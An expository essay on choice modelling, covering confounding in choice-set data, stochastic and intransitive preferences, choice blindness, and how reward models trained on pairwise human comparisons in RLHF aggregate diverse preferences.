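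Zhang and colleagues' test on 81,086 trips in London is more informative because the data include travellers' age and gender. The network still predicted choices better than models that allow for differences between people but not for context. But age and gender leave out many differences in taste, and those tastes can affect which options people have. Someone who hates driving may have chosen to live near a station, so her short walk to the train would be partly a result of her tastes.

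### Weighting the choices or modelling the people

Researchers who know enough about the people choosing can correct for confounding in two ways. The first, *inverse probability weighting*, weights each choice in proportion to 1 divided by the probability that someone with that person's characteristics would see the set they saw. Choices by people who were unlikely to see their set therefore count more.

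A cat person has a 3 in 4 chance of seeing only the cat and the dog, so each cat person in that group counts as 4/3 of a person. A dog person has a 1 in 4 chance, so each counts as 4 people. The 300 cat people then count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200, which are their numbers in the population. With these weights, 100 cat people and 900 dog people choose a dog, or 62.5 per cent of the total. The same calculation for the set with the fish also gives 62.5 per cent, so the apparent effect disappears.

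*Regression control* includes the characteristics in the choice model instead. In the pet example, a researcher would estimate separate weights for cat people and dog people and find that neither group's odds change when a fish is offered.

Weighting requires the recorded characteristics to explain who sees which set, so that people with the same characteristics who face different sets don't systematically differ in their tastes. Every kind of person must also have some chance of seeing every set. Regression requires the characteristics to explain people's preferences, and the model must have the right form.

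A travel agent might choose which hotels to offer by looking only at each customer's file. A researcher with the same files could use weighting, even if the files left out much of what customers like. If the agent also used what customers said on the phone, the files would no longer fully explain the offers, and weighting could fail. Regression could still work, but only if the files described customers' tastes well.

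Tomlinson and colleagues found that weighting the Expedia bookings changed how important price appeared to be. To see how this can happen, suppose half of all travellers are on a budget and choose an £80 hotel over a £130 one 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are on expenses and choose each hotel half the time. The site shows this pair to 20 per cent of the budget travellers and 80 per cent of those on expenses. With 100 travellers in each group, 18 of the 20 budget travellers who see the pair choose the cheaper hotel, as do 40 of the 80 on expenses. That is 58 per cent of the people who saw the pair, but weighting gives 70 per cent, the correct figure for all travellers. The raw data therefore make price look less important than it is. If the site had shown the pair mainly to budget travellers, the raw data would have made price look more important than it is.

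Weighting has practical limits. Someone who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing her set counts as 1,000 people, so a few unusual customers can dominate the result. Sets in Zhang and colleagues' version of the Expedia data have up to 38 hotels, so most will appear only once. A researcher therefore can't count how often each kind of traveller saw a given set and must estimate the probabilities with another model, which may be wrong.

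Weighting also doesn't remove the effects of mixing people with different tastes. Correct weights only reproduce the results of a randomised experiment, in which the cinema's audience would still violate IIA.

If researchers know nothing about the people, Tomlinson and colleagues suggest using the choice sets, for instance by grouping people who saw similar options and fitting a separate model to each group. This can improve predictions, but it can't show what a group would do with options it never saw. Economists have also developed methods for cases where researchers don't know which options each person had. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) presents one that allows any relationship between people's preferences and their options, provided that each person had at least a certain number of options.

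### Recommender systems that learn from their own selections

Recommender systems produce confounding in normal use. They select films, products or hotels that a person will probably like, record what she chooses, and use that record to make the next selection. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) calls the result *exposure bias*, meaning that what a system shows people influences the data it learns from, and so its later recommendations.

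In its simplest form, this bias comes from ignoring the choice set. Suppose a streaming service lists one film for 900 viewers and another for 100, and half of the viewers who see each film listed watch it. The first film gets 450 views and the second gets 50. If the service ranks films by views, it will promote the first even more, although viewers were equally likely to watch either film when they saw it listed. Recording which films each viewer could have chosen solves this problem.

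It doesn't solve confounding. The service may have shown the second film only to the 100 viewers most likely to enjoy it, in which case the figure for everyone else would be far below 50 per cent. To correct for this, the service also needs to know how likely it was to show the film to each viewer.

Recommender systems have an advantage over travel surveys because the company that runs the system can record the exact probability of each selection of options it shows and everything that went into it. These records satisfy the main assumption of weighting if they also include whatever the viewer did to shape the list, such as typing a search or setting a filter. But many systems always show the options with the highest predicted scores. If a viewer had no chance of being shown a horror film, the weight would be 1 divided by 0, and no correction can recover what she would have thought of it.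 The usual remedy is to pick some of the options at random, though this makes some recommendations worse.

A company that mistakes confounding for a choice-set effect can also end up changing what it shows people for no good reason. For example, a pet shop that fitted a context model to its sales might start showing fish to everyone in the hope of selling more dogs.

### Different shops, different customers

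In the supermarket wine study, choices shifted slightly towards whichever of two popular wines dominated the average of the others on sale. Devine and colleagues explain that the choice sets varied because stores stocked different wines. The shift could therefore reflect differences between the stores' customers, unless the analysis controlled for them.

It controlled for the number of wines in the set, their average and highest price, their average and highest rating, and whether it was a weekend. It included no terms for individual stores or customers. The only information about customers was whether they bought wine often, and only a follow-up analysis used it.

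Differences between customers could easily bias the result toward an attraction effect. The more expensive wine in a pair can dominate the average of the others only if their average price is even higher, which is most likely in a store with an expensive range. If such stores are in richer areas, more of their customers would choose the expensive wine anyway. Controlling for average price and rating removes some of this difference, but two stores with the same averages can still have different customers.

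The differences wouldn't have to be large. The estimated shifts were about 2 percentage points towards the cheaper wine when it dominated the average one, and about 1 point towards the better wine when it did. Suppose some customers choose the cheaper wine 70 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent. If one store has equal numbers of each and another has 55 per cent of the first kind, the cheaper wine's share will be 50 per cent in the first store and 52 per cent in the second.

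Confounding may still not explain any of the result. A better test would compare each store with itself on days when it had different wines on sale, so that lasting differences between stores would cancel out. Because the data come from loyalty cards, Devine and colleagues could also compare purchases by the same customer. Customers made fewer than five purchases each on average, and most never bought from the same pair of wines twice, but among hundreds of thousands of customers there might be enough who did. If the same customer bought the cheaper wine one week and the better one the next, differences between customers couldn't explain the switch, although the occasion might, for example if the second bottle was for a dinner party.

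## Why one person chooses differently at different times

A customer may buy the cheaper wine one week and the better one the next because the selection changed. But people also switch when the options are the same. So some of the switches that follow the introduction of a decoy would have happened anyway, and we can't tell how many unless we know why people are inconsistent.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes two common interpretations of a person choosing differently at different times. Either her preference changes, or it stays the same and she doesn't always act on it. She might also be varying her choices on purpose, or have had no preference until somebody asked.

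### Four explanations

The first explanation is *noise around a fixed preference*. The person chooses x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where the utilities never change and ε is a new error each time. In the *drift diffusion model* from psychology, the error arises while she is thinking. At each moment she gets a noisy signal about which option is better and adds it to a running total:

$$X(t) = X(t-1) + \alpha\,[u(x) - u(y)] + \varepsilon(t)$$

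In a drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between x and y adds up noisy evidence about which has the higher utility. She chooses x if the total reaches an upper limit and y if it reaches a lower one. When the utilities are close, the total drifts slowly, so she takes longer and makes more mistakes.

A person with a *varying preference* has a definite ranking at every moment and always acts on it, but the ranking changes. The probability that she chooses x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. For example, someone who wants soup on cold days and salad on hot ones isn't making a mistake on either. A random utility model can describe both this person and one who makes errors. But if one option is worse than another in every respect, only the person who makes errors might choose it, because someone with a varying preference would never rank it first.

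In *deliberate randomising*, she prefers a random mixture of the options to any one of them for certain. If V is the value she puts on a prospect, then V(½x + ½y) is greater than both V(x) and V(y). Suppose she can't decide whether enjoyment or health matters more at lunch, so she judges each plan by the lower of its average scores for the two. A burger scores 10 for enjoyment and 0 for health, and a sandwich scores 4 for both. Any chance of having the burger would bring the average health score below 4, so she always has the sandwich. Then the café adds a salad, which scores 0 for enjoyment and 10 for health. Tossing a coin between the burger and the salad averages 5 on both, which beats the sandwich. Adding the salad therefore raises her probability of choosing the burger from zero to 50 per cent.

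This violates regularity, although she still values mixtures in the same way. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues show that their model of deliberate randomising implies such violations, because the options in a set can complement one another.

Finally, a *constructed preference* is one that she puts together while answering, from the considerations that seem relevant at the time. The test is whether two equivalent ways of asking lead her to favour different options. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic cases: people choose A over B but rate B higher, and they choose differently when a 90 per cent survival rate is described as a 10 per cent mortality rate. Ordinary noise could make her less consistent under one wording, but she would still choose the same option more than half the time under both.

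The difference between a varying preference and a constructed one can be small. A person's preference varies if different considerations happen to come to mind on different days, but she is constructing it if the wording determines which ones come to mind.

| Explanation | Same question again at once | One option worse in every respect | A coin toss for a small fee | Equivalent wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
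| Noise | Same answer, unless she thinks again | Sometimes chooses it | May pay by mistake | Same favourite |
| Varying preference | Same answer, unless her mood changes | Never chooses it | Never pays | Same favourite |
| Deliberate randomising | May switch | Never chooses it | May pay | Same favourite |
| Constructed preference | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Favourite may change |

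### Asking the same question three times

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) compared repetitions of the same choice that were far apart with repetitions in a row. Their 80 students chose one lottery from each pair. In one pair, the first lottery paid 50 cents or $4.50 with equal chances, and the second paid between $1.60 and $2.80.

The students first answered each of ten questions three times, spread among the other questions, without being told that it would repeat. They also saw each question a fourth time, with the added option of paying five cents to have a computer toss a coin. Later, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the researchers told them in advance about the repetition. One randomly selected round determined what each student earned from these choices, so nobody could win money from several different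 lotteries.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of students changed at least one answer, and 71 per cent did so even when the repetitions were in a row. Almost all the changes were in four questions without an obvious best answer. At least once, 29 per cent of students paid for the coin.

The repetitions in a row are the most informative part, because someone who has just decided has little reason to think again and her mood is unlikely to change within seconds. The students don't seem to have thought again, since on the hard questions they took a median of seven seconds to answer the first time and two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it took to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva classify 61 per cent of the students as deliberate randomisers because they switched in both parts. Another 23 per cent switched only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits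 noise or a varying preference, and 6 per cent never switched.

The students' own explanations are consistent with this. Two coders classified the explanations of students who had switched during the announced repetitions. Of the 52 students whose explanations they classified the same way, 41 said they had switched on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. Higher stakes didn't eliminate switching, since 13 of 26 students at another university switched when prizes went up to $45.

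Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a preference could in principle change between consecutive questions. A more ordinary concern is that people who are told they will be asked the same question three times may think the researcher wants varied answers.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute how much deliberate randomising explains. The original experiment found that small differences in expected utility couldn't account for the switching once the analysis controlled for whether a question was hard. But the hard questions were also the ones with very small differences, and no questions had medium-sized differences, so the analysis couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of closeness in value. In a new experiment with 37 test questions, most of them in the missing middle range, people became steadily less consistent as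 the options got closer in value. If this inconsistency had been deliberate, the mixtures people picked when they could openly randomise should have matched the proportions in their own repeated choices, but they didn't.

In another of the new experiments, people took a costly coin toss only 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of 221 never took one. The other 25 per cent did so at least once, close to the original 29 per cent, so the two teams largely agree that some people like to randomise. The new results concern repetitions that are spread out, so they don't explain why 71 per cent switched when the repetitions were in a row. Most plausibly, many people vary their answers on purpose when they know a question will recur, while most inconsistency in ordinary experiments is noise in choices between options of similar value.

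### Cycles in one person's choices

The previous section showed that different people's answers can form a cycle when pooled, even if none of those people has cyclical preferences. The same can happen when a researcher pools one person's answers from different days. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time.

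Her preferences look *intransitive*, meaning that she prefers x to y and y to z but not x to z. In fact, she always picks whichever place is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days they meet, and each building gives a different ranking:

| Day | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
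| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

A varying preference can't produce just any pattern, though. Write P_xy for the probability of choosing x over y. On any day when she ranks x above y and y above z, she must also rank x above z. The first two have to coincide with a probability of at least P_xy + P_yz − 1, so P_xz can't be lower than that. Rearranged, this is the *triangle inequality*:

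$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices form a consistent ranking, but he fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices.

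The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Eight students chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, and Tversky looked for cycles in their majority choices. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested the same data against the triangle inequalities. Six students violated at least one inequality, but only one student's violations were larger than chance would easily explain, even though Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed to choose in cycles.

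They then ran a similar experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students they hadn't selected in this way. Of the 54 sets of results, two broke the inequalities significantly, and a 5 per cent error rate would produce two or three by chance. But both came from the same student, who may have been a real exception. The test could have found more exceptions if they had been common. When the researchers simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that break the inequalities, the test detected the violation in 77 per cent of them.

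Someone with one fixed ranking who makes a mistake in 10 per cent of choices would also pass, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 is below 1, so this doesn't show that the students' preferences varied. The reanalysis does show that a theory of variable preferences has to be tested against the probabilities it allows, which can't be done by counting majority cycles.

Data on response times have reopened the dispute. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use the finding that people answer slowly when options are nearly tied. If cycles were due to noise, they should usually include a slow choice. But every choice was fast in 54 per cent of the majority cycles in one existing dataset and 90 per cent in another.

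These counts alone aren't decisive, because the adviser would also answer quickly every day. But the researchers' full method combines response times with choice frequencies, and they argue that no mixture of transitive preferences could produce the cycles it identifies. In many of these cycles, people repeatedly accept slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning, but choose the first gamble over the last when they compare the two directly. So some intransitive preferences are probably real, though majority cycles are a poor way to count them.

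### The scale problem

Even when noise around a fixed preference is the right explanation, choices don't reveal how strong the preference is. Suppose a person would pay d pounds a month more for flat A than for flat B, and the two have the same rent. In the logit model, she chooses A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\lambda d)}$$

where λ measures how consistently she acts on her preference. The formula contains only the product of λ and d, so her choices between these two flats can't tell us either number separately. Economists call this the *scale problem*.

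Amira is careful but has only a mild preference, while Ben is careless and has a strong one:

| | Extra rent they would pay for A (d) | Consistency (λ) | λ × d | Choose A at equal rents | Choose A when it costs £20 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | £20 | 0.1 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Ben | £80 | 0.025 | 2 | 88% | 82% |

At equal rents, nobody could tell Amira and Ben apart. Changing the rent reveals the difference, because £20 cancels out Amira's whole preference but only a quarter of Ben's. This works because rent provides a common unit for measuring both preferences, but it doesn't show whether £20 matters equally to them.

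The opposite mistake is to see a difference in taste where there is none. Suppose Chris would also pay £20 more for A but is as careless as Ben, so he chooses A only 62 per cent of the time when the rents are equal. A researcher who assumed that everyone was equally consistent would conclude that Amira's preference was four times as strong as his. A mixture model with the same assumption could put them in different taste groups.

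*Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that it is usually wrong to assume the random part of utility is the same size for different people, or for one person at different times. The paper therefore urges caution about models said to estimate how tastes are distributed across a population.

How consistently someone chooses might also depend on the choice set. If a third flat makes the decision more tiring and halves Amira's λ, her odds of choosing A over B fall from 7.4 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. If she picks the third flat 3 per cent of the time, B's share of her choices rises from 12 to 26 per cent. This violates regularity, even though she would still pay £20 more for A than for B.

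Some decoy results resemble a loss of consistency, but that doesn't explain the ventilator experiment, where adding patient D brought the public's choices between A and B close to an even split. Inconsistency could have done that only if people had chosen almost at random, and then D would have received close to a third of the choices instead of hardly any.

Response times can also help recover preferences from noisy choices (Alos-Ferrer and colleagues, 2018, *Time will tell*). If Amira decides quickly between one pair of flats and slowly between another, her preference is probably stronger in the first pair. Comparing her response times with Ben's is riskier, because he may answer quickly out of carelessness.

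### Choice blindness

The scale problem arises only if there is a preference to measure. *Choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another, seems to cast doubt on this. In the original experiments, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive, and researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

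Wu (2026) tried this with text in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of answers written by an AI system and picked the better one. On the next page, they saw the answer they had picked and were asked to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading identifying it as their choice. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

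One participant chose between two answers to the question of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. One answer explained the link with Venus, and the other wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant chose the first, then saw the second and praised it as "specific and accurate". Wu takes such cases as evidence that people construct preferences while answering.

Poor memory is a simpler explanation. The participants had just read two unfamiliar texts on the same subject, and the page for justifying their choice showed only one, with no label showing whether it had been on the left or the right. Someone can have a real preference between two texts and still not remember, a moment later, which phrases were in which. It is also unsurprising that people could find something good to say about the text in front of them.

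They also had little at stake. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, and guessing would have matched about half, so many of the pairs may have been nearly tied, or they may have read them without much care. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a constructed preference, which rests on real considerations, from a *non-attitude*, where a person answers without having a preference. A person could fail to notice a swap in either case.

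The 91 per cent also does not mean that people were unaware of nearly every swap. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported anything wrong. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that a company collecting such judgments would see the same data either way. That is a fair point about data collection, but it doesn't help show where the preferences came from.

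People are better at noticing swaps that involve opinions they already hold. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, they noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time. This fits the idea that people construct more of their preferences when a subject is new to them, but a familiar opinion would also be easier to remember.

Later choices are better evidence. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face later favoured it, and in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In those cases, the swap seems to have changed what people wanted. To test whether the same happens with text, a researcher could keep both answers visible while people justify their choice, pay them for spotting errors, and offer the same pair again a week later. If people who had accepted a swap were then more likely than people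 whose choices were not swapped to choose the answer they first rejected, poor memory of the texts would not be enough to explain the difference.

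## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers train chatbots on large numbers of judgments like the ones Wu's participants made. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses these picks to train a *reward model*, a function that scores any answer, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

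A reward model puts all answers on a single scale, so the scores of two answers can depend on which other answers annotators compared them with. This can happen even when annotators see only two answers at a time and a third can't sway their choice.

### From a comparison to a score

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set out the standard procedure:

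1. For a prompt x, an annotator sees two candidate answers, y and y′, and picks one.
2. A language model turns the prompt and each answer into a long list of numbers, and a small final layer turns each list into a single score, r(x, y).
3. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the annotator picks y:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-[r(x,y) - r(x,y')])}$$

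4. The training program calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual pick. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over all the comparisons.

Suppose the two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The model then gives the first a 73 per cent chance of being picked. If the annotator picks it, the penalty is 0.31, and if she picks the other, the penalty is 1.31. Training raises the score of the answer she picked and lowers the score of the other, with larger changes when the model gave her pick a lower probability. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called *direct preference optimisation*. This method uses the same formula, and Dong and colleagues show that their main results also apply to it.

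The formula assumes that an answer has the same score whatever annotators compare it with. The odds of choosing A over C must therefore equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, as in the Luce product rule, so the predicted preferences can't form a cycle. In an example from Dong and colleagues, pooled picks among three answers form the same two-thirds cycle as the adviser's meeting places. The best a reward model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for each pair.

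The formula also gives each answer a single score for all annotators, which assumes that they have the same tastes. Using the scores to predict choices among three or more answers further assumes IIA, which data from pairs can't test. And because a given gap in score always implies the same probability, the formula assumes that annotators are equally consistent on every question. If they aren't, the scale problem applies here too, and a small gap may reflect either a weak preference or careless annotators.

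### How a third answer can change the winner

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a mild headache. Answer A recommends a painkiller, answer B recommends the same painkiller and adds a warning about the dose, and answer C only tells the user to see a doctor. Sixty per cent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40 per cent dislike medical advice without a warning and rank them B, C, A. Each annotator's ranking stays the same whichever answers are shown, so nobody shows a choice-set effect.

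If annotators compare only A and B, A wins 60 per cent of the time and gets the higher score. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the results are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first. The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A. These scores imply that annotators pick B over A 58 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 40 per cent of the time.

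The model gets this wrong because it has to fit three results with only one score per answer. Everyone prefers B to C, so B must be far above C. But 40 per cent prefer C to A, so C can't be very far below A. The scores that fit best overall put B above A, which gets the comparison between those two wrong.

Which answer scores highest also depends on how often annotators see each pair. If they compare A with B exactly twice as often as they compare either with C, A and B get equal scores. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first. A developer could therefore change which answer the chatbot learns to give by changing the mix of pairs, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

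Annotators may see only two answers to each prompt. The same problem can still arise between kinds of answer, because a reward model learns to score features that recur across prompts, such as warnings and refusals. The kinds of answer annotators see often depend on what the chatbot already tends to write, much as a recommender system's data depend on what it shows people.

### The Borda count and hidden context

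An answer's average win rate against the others is a version of its *Borda count*, the points total that decided the vote in the earlier example of Arrow's condition. The five voters in that example had these same rankings in the same proportions, and they also elected B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count if annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can give any answer any score. A developer who pools many people's judgments has therefore adopted a voting rule, probably without intending to.

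Like most voting rules, this one rewards tactical voting. If the 60 per cent who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first with an average win rate of 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for C and 40 per cent for B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, the day of the week, and a passing error of judgment. Hidden context therefore covers both differences between people and variation within a person.

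Their main illustration is a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to a low-income user and −1 to a high-income one, compared with 0 for other content, and 80 per cent of users are from high-income families. The information is worth 1.2 per user on average, but it loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so training on the reward model teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

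A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. The headache example is consistent with very different strengths of preference:

| | Value of A, B and C to the 60% | Value of A, B and C to the 40% | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the warning matters a lot to the 40% | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Adding the warning matters a lot to the 60% | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

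Both rows produce the same comparisons, so the reward model ranks B first in both, though B has the higher average value only in the top row. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has. They don't claim that average value is always the right goal, and they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

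### Why pairs can't show which answers are alike

A correlated probit reward model could account for some of these differences by giving correlated rewards to answers that tend to appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that comparisons of pairs aren't enough to determine these correlations, because with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of average rewards and correlations produce the same set of pairwise choice probabilities.

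Pairwise comparisons provide too few probabilities to determine all the unknowns in a correlated probit model. Three answers form three pairs, so the data provide three probabilities. The model has four unknowns, even after we exclude those that no choice could reveal, such as a constant added to every score. With ten answers, there are 45 pairs and 53 unknowns.

Asking annotators to pick the best of three answers provides information that pairwise comparisons lack. If people split evenly on every pair but pick one answer about half the time when shown all three, the other two are probably near-copies of each other, like the two buses in the example with the car.

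The proof recovers the probability of each full ranking. For answers i, j and k, the probability that i beats j and j beats k equals the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of the three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that these ranking probabilities determine all the averages and correlations that choices can reveal. They also give an efficient way to estimate them, although the number of judgments needed grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

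In the headache example, 60 per cent of annotators would pick A as the best of three, 40 per cent would pick B, and nobody would pick C. The Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the pairwise comparisons predict 38, 51 and 11 per cent, so a few hundred best-of-three judgments would show that the predictions were wrong.

The practical gains have been modest so far. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well models could predict a person's preference between two options from their ranking of four others. On artificial data with strong correlations and options that were equally popular on average, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 per cent of the time. A logit model and a probit model trained on pairs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

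On real rankings and ratings of sushi, jokes and films, the probit fitted to best-of-three choices beat the probit fitted to pairs by up to about 5 percentage points. But it beat the plain logit by at most 2 points, and usually not at all. Some options in these datasets are much more popular than others, which the logit captures well. None of the data involved chatbot answers.

The correlations may be more useful for deciding which options to offer together. The researchers used each model to find the best menu of two kinds of sushi. The logit's menu had two cuts of tuna. The best-of-three probit's menu had one tuna and sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate, and more people found their favourite on that menu. Choosing which drafts a chatbot should show a user is a similar problem.

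### Near-copies and decoys in tests of judges

Researchers can learn something about similarity from pairs if they know in advance which options are alike. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family, in 64.7 per cent of their head-to-head votes, excluding ties, but their results against other models implied only 60.3 per cent.

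Across all the models, votes between two versions of the same model were as lopsided as if the gap in their scores were 37 per cent larger. The figure was 26 per cent for different sizes of a model and 12 per cent for other models from the same company. Newer votes showed the same pattern, but there were too few of them to estimate it as precisely. Correlated utilities would produce this pattern, because when two answers share most of their features, fewer other differences can affect the vote and the better answer wins more reliably. Bakshi and colleagues can't tell whether this happens within each vote or because voters differ in how much they like the features that related models share.

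They also tested larger choice sets, using four language models as judges. Companies often use such judges instead of human annotators because they are cheaper. Each judge picked the best of three answers to each of 200 prompts. Two answers came from models A and B, and the third came from either a sibling of A or an unrelated model of similar strength. The odds of picking B over A were about 10 per cent higher when the third answer came from A's sibling, which is the similarity effect. The effect was smaller when the researchers compared choices within a single prompt (about 3 per cent, which could be chance), though it was still clear for two of the four judges. Part of the overall effect may therefore come from mixing prompts on which both siblings did well with prompts on which both did badly.

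Human ratings gave weaker evidence. In a dataset where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found a clear similarity effect for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

Tests with dominated decoys are rarer. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports an attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job candidates. When the qualifications were numerical, the effect fitted the idea that a decoy works best if the target strictly dominates it. But the first experiment on hiring a mechanical engineer found no effect in GPT-4, and both models are now several generations old.

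*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives* (2026), a newer, preregistered study, found the opposite of an attraction effect in Jev, a hosted model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. In tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions, adding an option similar to a wrong answer lowered that answer's probability and shifted the odds slightly towards the correct answer, whereas an attraction effect would have shifted them towards the wrong one.

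An added option changed Jev's top choice in 5 or 6 per cent of questions, or 15 per cent when it was a clone of an existing option. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 85 and 86 per cent for most kinds of added option. However, one category of question can resemble another without being a worse version of it, so this test is better evidence about near-copies than about decoys.

There seems to be no published test of whether adding a clearly worse answer changes which of two other answers human annotators prefer. The earlier evidence suggests that any effect would be small, because a chatbot's answer is more like a film or a drink than like a product described by two numbers. The effect might be larger if annotators first rated each answer for accuracy and clarity, because they would then have numbers to compare. An inexpensive experiment could test this by showing some annotators answers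 A and B, and others A, B and a copy of A with an obvious error added.

### What the remedies need

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

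| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52% | 73% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 4% | 50% |
| Standard, both | 25% | 68% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32% | 66% |
| Distributional, both, near-lowest score | 13% | 66% |

The bottom two rows use the same distributional model, the version that better avoided jailbreaks of the two tested. Judging answers by their average score made this model worse than the standard one, so the range of scores didn't help by itself. The improvement came from judging each answer by close to the lowest score in its range. This rule suits jailbreaks, where a minority's strong objection ought to count. It would not get the Pell Grant information chosen, because the lowest score for that information comes from the high-income majority.

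Training a separate reward model for each group of annotators would reveal that 60 per cent prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B. If the developer could also tell which group a user belonged to, the chatbot could give everyone their favourite. But the developer would need to know who made each judgment, would have less data for each group, and would still have to decide what to do when everyone must get the same answer.

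Response times could show how strong a preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the drift diffusion model to derive a simple formula. Let z be +1 if the annotator picks y and −1 if she picks y′, and let t be how long she takes. Then, in suitable units,

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{average of } z}{\text{average of } t}$$

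If annotators always pick the better answer in two pairs, but take two seconds on the first pair and eight on the second, the gap in score is four times as large for the first pair. Their choices alone would show only that both gaps are large.

Sun and colleagues tested whether response times improve predictions of people's choices, using data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Their model used 16 choices from a new group to predict another choice from that group. For groups unlike those in its training data, accuracy was 63 per cent with choices alone and 71 per cent when response times were added. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports large gains from response times on comparisons of images.

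Foods and images are both quick to take in, but an annotator comparing two long chatbot answers spends most of the time reading, so a slow response may just mean that the text was long. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect. A careless annotator who answers quickly, as Ben might, would look like one with strong preferences.

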